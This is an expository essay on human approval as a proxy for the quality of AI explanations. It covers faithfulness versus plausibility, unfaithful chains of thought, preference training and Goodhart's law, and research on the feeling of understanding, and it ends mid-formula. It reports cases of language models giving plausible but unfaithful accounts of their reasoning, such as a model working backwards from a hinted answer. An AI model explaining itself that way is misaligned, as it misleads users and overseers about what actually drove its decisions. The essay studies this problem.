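# Human approval as a proxy for the quality of explanations

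## What an explanation can get right, and what a proxy is

AI systems often give reasons for what they do. A chatbot explains why it recommends one treatment over another, and a bank's credit system sends a letter explaining a refusal. Developers and researchers need to tell good explanations from bad ones, and they commonly do this by showing readers an explanation and recording whether they like it or prefer it to another. Companies also train AI systems on such judgements, so readers' tastes shape the explanations that later systems produce.

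Readers see the explanation but rarely the process behind it. Their approval is a proxy for accuracy, which is much harder to observe, and they can approve of inaccurate explanations or reject accurate ones.

### One refusal, four properties

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on small loans. An applicant earns £19,000 a year, and the lender's rules set a minimum of £22,000. The system refuses the loan, and the refusal letter gives low income as the reason. In fact, the system based its decision on the postcode. It would have approved the same applicant at an address across the river, and it would have refused anyone at this address who earned £40,000.

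The applicant's income is too low, and refusal was the right outcome under the lender's rules. The explanation is therefore *correct*, meaning that its claims about its subject are true and its argument supports a right answer. It is not *faithful*, because a faithful explanation gives what actually led the system to its answer, and income played no part in the decision. In "we refused because your income is too low", the word "because" can introduce either a good reason for refusing or the actual cause of the refusal, and most people who open such a letter will probably take it as both.

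Which property matters depends on who is asking. A manager who only wants to know whether the loan should go ahead can use the letter as it stands, but it doesn't show the applicant what to change, because a second application fails even after a pay rise to £25,000. A regulator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would find no sign of it in the letter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can also reach a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it got there. If the applicant had earned £40,000, the refusal would have been a bad decision, but a letter giving the postcode as the reason would have been faithful. Where the difference between the two properties is unimportant, "accurate" covers both.

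An explanation is *plausible* when a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is accurate. The income letter is plausible because people know that lenders look at income. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may convince a lay person while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Similarly, an applicant whose cousin across the river got the same loan on the same pay would not believe the income letter. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". This definition is slightly weaker, since people can follow an argument and still reject it.

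*Fluent* means easy to read and follow. Fluency is one cause of plausibility, but it isn't enough on its own. "We refused this loan because you applied on a Tuesday" is as easy to read as the sentence about income, but it would convince nobody.

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "We refused because of your postcode. In our records, borrowers there have missed more payments than average." | "We refused because of your postcode." |
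| **Unfaithful** | "We refused because your income is too low." | "We refused because you applied on a Tuesday." |

Both faithful letters give the same cause. The longer one adds a sentence that makes the cause look sensible (assuming the system did pick up the pattern from those records). A careful rater could still prefer the income letter to the bare postcode letter, because the income letter is better on the evidence the rater has.

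### Reasoning written before the answer, and reasons written after it

If the lender's system is a language model, it can give reasons before its answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, or after it, in a *post-hoc explanation*. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so only words written before the answer can influence it.

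That makes a chain of thought more likely to be faithful, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the model writes: "Income £19,000. Minimum £22,000. Below the minimum. Refuse." Those lines may have produced the refusal, but the postcode was also in the input and may have determined the answer before the model wrote the first line. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains, distinguishes two patterns. In one, as in the postcode case, the steps rationalise a predetermined answer. In the other, the steps look coherent but have no real causal link to the question or the answer.

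Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain. Each step must matter causally, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the soundness condition because a model may really have reasoned badly. The loan chain is sound but fails the other three conditions. Changing "below the minimum" to "above the minimum" does not change the refusal.

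Real systems show the same pattern. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. One part resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and another part did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. The school method does give 95, and the explanation was correct and plausible, but like the income letter, it was not faithful. A chain of thought was unfaithful in a related way when the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The written steps appeared to lead to 4, but the tracing showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would give that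 answer.

Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model runs many computations in parallel, whereas a written explanation is sequential. Post-hoc explanations have a further weakness, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, because a model generates them by the same process that produced its prediction, without access to information about how that process went. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites similar findings about people, who give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly changed.

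On hard problems, however, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, and Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness must therefore be judged task by task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further, arguing that many supposedly unfaithful chains of thought are only incomplete, since no short text can list every influence on an answer. That seems right for a system that weighed both income and postcode but mentioned only income. It does not apply to the lender's system, where income made no difference and the omitted factor decided the case.

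### What human judgement can measure

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) drew this distinction before chatbots, for simple models that researchers fit to complex ones in order to explain them. Herman calls a strategy descriptive if it matches the underlying model as closely as the chosen format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the reader. Herman did not object to persuasion in itself. A decision tree forty levels deep may describe a model well but be useless to anyone, and cutting it to ten levels already counts as persuasive.

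People trust models that match their expectations, so Herman worried that readers with a faulty idea of how a system works would at some point give higher ratings to explanations that agree with that idea. For example, an applicant who assumes that lenders go by income will rate the letter about income higher. Herman expected publication to make this worse, because methods that score well get published and other researchers copy them. To address this, Herman proposed building the fullest description first and simplifying it in a separate step, so that researchers keep control over how much accuracy they give up. The position paper had no experiments, but it described the problem before anyone trained large language models on ratings.

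Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness more sharply and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

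They concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because someone able to judge whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The loan case supports this. A rater with the letter and the application form can check the income, but neither document shows that the postcode decided the outcome. A rater allowed to resubmit the form with a different address could find out in a minute, but the test of faithfulness would then be the resubmission, and the rater's opinion of the prose would add nothing to it.

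An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misstated what the model had relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a person achieve a concrete goal, as distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility.

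In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model did and loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the two differ. They wanted to know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and regions of input. "Your income is too low" might faithfully explain nearly all of the lender's refusals and fail only in a few postcodes. Both a verdict of "unfaithful" on the whole system and a high average score would hide that pattern.

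### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers use human judgement anyway, because they can collect it. Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between alternative outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs in place of people. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

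A reward model assigns each text a number r. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers text A to text B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the income letter scores 2 and the bare postcode letter scores 1, the model predicts that raters will choose the income letter 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the choices raters made. Those choices are the only evidence about quality in the calculation, which includes no information about how the lender's system reached its decision.

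*Preference training* means adjusting a model so that people or a reward model will score its outputs higher. One widely used variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model, as Lambert explains. It adjusts the language model directly on pairs of texts, making the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

In *best-of-n*, the developer draws n outputs from the language model, scores them all and keeps the top one, leaving the model unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives the income letter 0.7, the longer postcode letter 0.5, the bare postcode letter 0.3 and the Tuesday letter 0.2. With those four drafts, best-of-4 sends the income letter. Preference training on the same scores would instead change the model so that it writes more letters like that one.

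### Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective". The standard warning about proxies comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

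*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might therefore restrict ring sales. Couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the correlation, though genuine, would collapse once the government used it to try to reduce births.

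Approval of explanations can work the same way. Suppose loan officers know why they refused an application and try to explain it truthfully. The clear and convincing letters may well come from the officers who understood the file best, in which case approval carries some information about accuracy. Once developers train a system on approval, its letters can score higher because they describe the actual decision better or because they describe one that readers prefer, and the rating does not distinguish between the two. How quickly the link between approval and accuracy weakens depends on how strongly the training optimizes for approval and on what raters can check.

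*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports measurements of methods that train a model's explanations to steer it towards the intended evidence. The explanations in this study are highlighted evidence rather than written reasons. Some of the methods clearly made the explanations more plausible, but gains in the model's actual reliance on the intended evidence, and in its resistance to misleading shortcuts, were weaker and less consistent. The paper connects this gap to Goodhart's law, but says that training on human-marked reasons can help when they match the real causes in the data.

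In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave a reason not to aim for plausibility at all. People explain things in order to learn, teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame and persuade. Persuasion is the explainer's goal, whereas a person who asks an AI system for an explanation wants to understand the decision and gains nothing from being persuaded to accept it. They therefore argued that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and should not count as a property of the explanation. Preference training creates this incentive directly, because explanations that convince the reader receive a higher reward.

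Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example that closely resembles the loan. One component of a system selects words from a film review, and another reads only those words and decides whether the review is favourable. The developers have trained the selector to imitate the words that people pick as reasons. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only by how short it is. The system wrongly marks the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would reverse its verdict if the word were "Hawaii". But the selector passes on "disappointed", because people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The usual standard counted this highlight as faithful because the second component saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg responded by redefining faithfulness as an accurate account of the causes of the decision.

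They describe the result as the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. "Lie" is a strong word for a text classifier, but the argument doesn't depend on intent, because the acceptable reason hides the real one either way. An explanation still has to be clear enough for the user to follow the steps the model took and decide whether they were reasonable. An applicant who learns from the letter that the postcode decided the matter may well find that reason unacceptable, but the letter has still explained the decision.

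## Why readers find some explanations satisfying

People who read the income letter and think "that makes sense" feel that they have understood the decision. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes this feeling as a kind of confidence that one has an adequate answer. People usually take it as a sign that the explanation is good and that they don't need to look for another. But the income letter produces this feeling even though it is unfaithful. Psychologists have studied what causes the feeling, and philosophers have argued about how far to trust it.

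### Overestimating one's own understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood familiar objects, such as zips and can openers, before and after explaining how the objects work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

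Participants rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but later researchers found the same drop in children and in novice and expert adults. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot be the whole cause. People notice immediately when they can't name a capital, but they can use a zip for years without discovering that they don't know what the slider does to the teeth.

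Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" covers both, and someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may treat information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge.

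In preregistered studies, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. Discovering gaps in their knowledge of zips should not have lowered those other ratings, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence after a hard task. If so, the size of the drop exaggerates how much people had overestimated their knowledge of zips.

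Someone rating an explanation is usually in the same position as these participants were at their first rating, because nobody has yet asked them to reconstruct the argument or use it.

### Irrelevant detail and empty reasons

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant information about the brain makes explanations more satisfying. One of their 18 items concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants saw versions with an added claim, irrelevant to both explanations, that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

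| Mean satisfaction | Good, no brain claim | Good, brain claim | Bad, no brain claim | Bad, brain claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and colleagues, 81 novices (scale −3 to 3) | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| Classroom replication, 887 students (scale −2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding an irrelevant claim about the brain hardly affected the novices' ratings of good explanations but raised their ratings of bad ones by 0.89 points, cutting the gap between the two by more than half. Bad explanations also got higher ratings with the claim from 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course. The 48 experts did not rate bad explanations higher when the claim was added, and they rated good ones lower.

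The classroom figures come from Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. They gave the curse-of-knowledge item to biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen over many years, and the students preferred the good explanation without the brain claim. That pattern became stable only after about 400 students, so a single class could easily have shown the opposite preference. The team then ran an online study with 430 people and all 18 items. Brain claims raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in the original study, but the team found no evidence that the claims raised ratings more for bad explanations than for good ones. The average rating was 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for bad ones. Ratings varied about as much with the phenomenon being explained as with the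 quality of the explanation.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate research on the appeal of such explanations had largely failed. This is most accurate for the separate claim that pictures of brain scans persuade people. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the research on pictures and found little support for that claim. In experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, while pictures had no additional effect. The evidence for the effect of text is stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

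In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that including neuroscience increased satisfaction independently of length. When 255 people compared good and bad explanations, they usually picked the good one. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they did not do so reliably when only the bad one contained neuroscience, and any reference to the brain was enough to cause this, even without jargon. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like regardless of accuracy, including extra causes and labels that merely name the thing to be explained.

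Prior belief matters too. When Scurich and Shniderman had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study, readers judged the same study sound or unsound depending on whether its result agreed with what they already thought. Herman had a similar worry about explanations of AI systems.

A reason that adds no information can still make people more likely to agree to a request. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) sent experimenters to ask people at a university photocopier whether they could go first. When the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush". With "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard the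 real one. People apparently examined the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait. The study had only 120 participants across six conditions, so the percentages are rough, and it measured compliance without asking whether anyone found the reason satisfying.

### Added detail and probability

Extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. For any two claims A and B,

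P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last term is at most 1, the combination can't be more probable than A alone. Judging it more probable is the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description fits her better, and 85% chose it, although it can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

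Some critics think that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable. Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman avoids this problem. In 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no one could have read it in contrast to the other. The suspension seemed over three times as probable when the invasion supplied a cause for it.

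How often people make the error depends on how the question is worded. When Fiedler (1988) asked how many out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, only about a fifth of participants made the error. People evidently can apply the rule when the format brings it to mind. A letter refusing a loan doesn't use that format. "We refused because of your postcode" makes one claim. Adding that borrowers there have missed more payments makes a second claim, which could be false. Readers are still likely to find the longer letter more believable.

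### Reasons people give for their own choices

People can also be wrong about why they themselves did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected them, nearly all denied it.

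In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs and later named a detergent. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across several categories, the word pairs doubled the rate of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it, rather than by citing the word pairs.

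Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour, and work out a likely cause from general ideas about why people do things. In a related study that supports this (Nisbett and Bellows, 1977), students judged a job applicant from a file whose details the experimenters varied, and said how much each detail had influenced them. People who had not judged the applicant guessed how much each detail would influence someone. The students' accounts closely matched these guesses but, except for judgements of the applicant's intelligence, hardly matched the actual influences.

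Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed pairs of photographs of faces to 120 people and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had, such as a pair of earrings.

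Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about their reasons, especially when the real cause is the one anybody would guess. But a listener's agreement is a weak check, because the listener and the person explaining share the same ideas about what usually makes people act. Both will accept "Tide is the best-known brand" as a reason for naming Tide, whether or not it was the real one.

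### The loveliest and the likeliest explanation

Scientists often argue that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. Peter Lipton, in a book of that name (1991, revised in 2004), distinguished two meanings of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the one the evidence makes most probable, while the *loveliest* is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. A good conspiracy theory is very unlikely, but it is lovely because it would explain many puzzling events at once.

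Lipton argued that "best" in "inference to the best explanation" has to mean loveliest. If it meant likeliest, the theory would amount to believing whatever is most probable, without explaining how to work that out. The theory is informative only if people can judge how lovely an explanation is and use that judgement to estimate how likely it is. Lipton claimed that people do reason this way, with some success. When scientists argue that a theory is true, they cite qualities that also make an explanation lovely, such as scope, precision, simplicity and a detailed mechanism.

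Lipton named two objections to treating an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its truth. Hungerford's objection, named after the novelist known for the line that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, is that loveliness varies too much between people to lead them to the truth. Lipton replied that reasonable conclusions vary too, because people start from different background knowledge. Voltaire's objection is that loveliness would be a good guide only if we happened to live in the loveliest of all possible worlds. Part of his reply to this was that every account of how people reason beyond their evidence has trouble showing why that reasoning should succeed.

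His main example supports the claim better. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why many more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in the ward next to it. Medical students, who came straight from dissecting corpses, worked in the deadlier ward, and midwives worked in the other. Contamination from corpses would explain both the difference and the similar illness that killed a colleague after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Bad air could not explain the difference, since it affected both wards. Deaths fell when Semmelweis made the students disinfect their hands.

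Semmelweis's explanation was lovely because it fitted contrasts that its rivals did not, and it led to a prediction that could have failed. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* argues that explanations help people generate new predictions, and that this is why inference to the best explanation makes sense in science. The reader of the income letter usually has one refusal and nothing to compare it with. Learning that the cousin across the river was approved would give the reader a contrast like those Semmelweis had, and would rule out the income explanation.

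### Trout's case against the sense of understanding

Trout is much less hopeful than Lipton. His argument has four steps:

1. People tend to accept an explanation, and stop looking for others, when it gives them a sense of understanding.
2. This sense is a kind of confidence, and knowing how things turned out strengthens it.
3. People are more confident than their accuracy warrants, and they don't notice how much knowing the outcome affects them.
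4. The sense of understanding is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to think an explanation true.

As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), who asked people about the most frequent causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

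Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. When later asked to recall their estimates, people remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to the things they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% showed this hindsight bias. An explanation comes after the event, so the person who judges it already knows the outcome. When a colleague claims that a psychological finding was obvious, Trout suggests testing them by saying that people are more likely to help in an emergency when more bystanders are present. The colleague will explain why, and you can then reveal that the experiment found the opposite.

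Trout adds that people can know things without any feeling of understanding. In experiments, listeners recognised words faster when they had heard the same speaker say them before, although they hadn't noticed they were learning voices. He also lists false theories that satisfied the people who held them, including alchemy and Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens.

These examples don't show how often the feeling accompanies true explanations, and Trout mentions that Darwin's theory and the evidence for molecules also produced the feeling. His figures on overconfidence support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. People were badly overconfident, but those who were more certain were also right more often, so their confidence was still some evidence that they were right. The figures come from factual questions. Trout sees no reason to expect people to do better with explanations,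 and Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that they do worse.

de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, took up Trout's challenge on behalf of understanding. He defends a pragmatic conception of it, on which it matters to knowledge and is more than a pleasant feeling. In later work, de Regt (2015) identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible to the scientists who use it, meaning that it has qualities they value because those qualities help them build models. It need not be true, since scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that they know to be false. On this view, an astronomer who could predict the planets' positions with Ptolemy's system had some understanding of them, even though the Earth is not at the centre.

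Khalifa, another philosopher of science, objects that de Regt gives no reason to think we would lose anything by describing understanding without referring to these special skills. But even if de Regt is right, most of Trout's warning about the feeling still holds. A skill can be tested, and an applicant who feels that the income letter has made everything clear will fail the test by wrongly predicting that a rise to £25,000 is enough to get the loan.

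### Clarity as a signal to stop inquiring

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) accepts the gap that Trout describes but doubts that people can simply ignore the feeling. Trout's advice to rely on tested predictions may suit a scientific community that works on a problem for generations, but someone choosing a candidate or a bank account has far less time.

Nguyen's argument starts from the fact that people can't fully investigate most of the matters they have to decide, so they need a quick way to judge that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop, so they keep thinking while they are confused and move on when things seem clear. People must be able to have this feeling without understanding, because checking that they understand would take the full investigation that the feeling lets them skip. Anyone who can make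 other people feel this clarity can therefore get them to stop thinking before they find the flaws in an explanation. People who don't care about accuracy have an advantage, because they can change any part of their account to make it clearer, while an honest explainer can only make changes that fit the facts.

To imitate understanding well, an account should give readers a moment when everything seems to make sense, then let them explain new cases easily. Nguyen finds that conspiracy theories do both. A believer can explain any disagreement as the work of the conspirators, and each such explanation feels like further insight. One flat-Earth believer told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable".

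Nguyen's other case involves no deception. A university where Nguyen once taught converted test scores into ratings for "learning outcomes" such as critical thinking, and its software passed these ratings up from course to department to university. Staff could trace every step and justify their teaching in terms that everyone in the institution accepted. Because this was so easy, they were less likely to ask whether the scores measured education. Administrators may adopt such measures for good reasons, but Nguyen argues that if the measures survive and spread because people find them so clear, this appeal is part of their function, whatever the designers intended.

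Nguyen presents the link between clarity and stopping inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. It explains why intelligent and careful people fall for oversimplified accounts, without assuming that they are lazy or gullible. Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that explain everything too easily, much as people have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious.

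### When ease is a good sign

Psychologists have studied one part of clarity called *processing fluency*, which is how easy or difficult it feels to take in information. Studies that Nguyen reviews found that people are more likely to believe ideas they have come across before and statements in a more legible typeface. Neither familiarity nor typeface makes a statement true, but information often feels easy to take in because the reader has experience with the subject, and people with experience are often more accurate.

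Reber and Unkelbach (2010) worked out when fluency is a useful cue. Suppose a reader considers 1,000 statements, of which half are true. The reader has already met 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, and the familiar ones feel easy. That makes 300 true statements and 100 false ones that feel easy, so an easy statement has a 75% chance of being true, compared with 50% for a statement picked at random. In general,

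odds that an easy statement is true = (P(easy if true) / P(easy if false)) × odds that any statement is true.

Here the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the starting odds are 1 to 1. The cue is useful because the reader has met more true statements than false ones, and Reber and Unkelbach showed that it becomes more useful as that imbalance grows. In a school with good textbooks, it is sensible to believe what feels familiar.

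Studies of sudden insight have found a similar pattern. Laukkonen and colleagues (2021) found that people who had an "aha" feeling while solving a problem were more likely to have the right answer. In an earlier study, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) induced the feeling by scrambling a word in a factual claim, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Readers who had an "aha" moment when they unscrambled the word rated the claim as more likely to be true, although solving the anagram gave them no evidence for it.

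Ease stops being a useful cue when someone can produce it without accuracy. If writers polish the false statements until 60% of them feel easy, the same share as for true ones, the ratio falls to 1 and ease carries no information. If they polish false statements harder, so that 90% of them feel easy, then 300 true and 450 false statements feel easy, and an easy statement has only a 40% chance of being true. Readers could in principle learn to distrust ease, since Reber and Unkelbach also found that people can change how they use it when it misleads them. But they need to find out that they were wrong. An engineer finds out when a bridge falls down, but an applicant who accepts the income letter may never find out. Ease can also be separated from accuracy without anyone intending to deceive, if a process keeps whichever texts readers find clearest and nobody checks those texts against the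 facts.

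## How explanations are rated, and what the ratings miss

Researchers mostly rate explanations in four ways. They ask readers to score an explanation on a scale, ask them to choose between explanations, measure how closely an explanation matches one that a person wrote, or have a language model judge it. All four kinds of rating usually depend only on the question, the answer and the text of the explanation.

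### Satisfaction scales and choices between explanations

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a program that comments on moves in Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, turned the remarks into rules for generating sentences, and trained a neural network to produce a suitable sentence for each move. The sentences were meant to resemble what a human player would say, and the paper states that they need not reflect how the program chose its moves.

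The team then asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food, and showed them videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave humanlike reasons, such as the need to wait for a gap. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values. Participants most often ranked the robot with humanlike reasons first and the numerical one last. One participant wrote that the top-ranked robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

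These raters saw the moves and heard the words, but they could not tell that the words came from a separate network that had no part in choosing the moves. The numerical robot may have been the most faithful of the three, since game-playing programs often choose whichever move has the highest value. The ranking shows which robot people would rather listen to, but it isn't evidence of which one explained its decisions.

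Rating scales also leave little room to show improvement when all the explanations are well written. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training that brings a model's explanations into line with its decisions. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of the explanations, which averaged 2.92 out of 3 before the training and 2.88 after it. The scale could hardly have registered an improvement of any kind, though the ratings were used only to check that the text was still readable.

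Making raters choose between two explanations avoids this ceiling, but one of them has to win even if both are unfaithful. The income letter would beat the Tuesday letter, although the postcode decided the case. The choice can also depend on the rater's task, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Among 183 people who had to predict the AI's verdict, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Among 65 who had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients.

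Those 65 people also trusted the ingredient lists more and were more likely to call them helpful. Both kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy overall. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists they had preferred, compared with 63% with similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people skipped it and accepted the recommendation.

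The ratings in this experiment partly tracked how much the AI helped. People rated it as more helpful when it gave explanations than when it gave only recommendations, and the explanations did raise their accuracy, from 68% to 74%. But the ratings failed to identify which kind of explanation was better. Although the group was small and the AI was simulated, the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

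### Comparing ratings with what the system does

An explanation that misdescribes a system can still help a person make better decisions, so better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings with a measure closer to faithfulness, which is whether an explanation lets people predict the system's other answers. It was the first paper to make this comparison for free-text explanations.

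In the paper's main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it says it isn't. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right, but it gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 handles such questions.

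To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human readers then said what the explanation implied about the system's answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the system will say pigs can use chopsticks, and readers had to follow that reasoning even though it is absurd. If the explanation implied nothing about a question, the researchers dropped it. *Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matched the system's answer:

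precision = (1 / |C\*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over every x′ in C\*.

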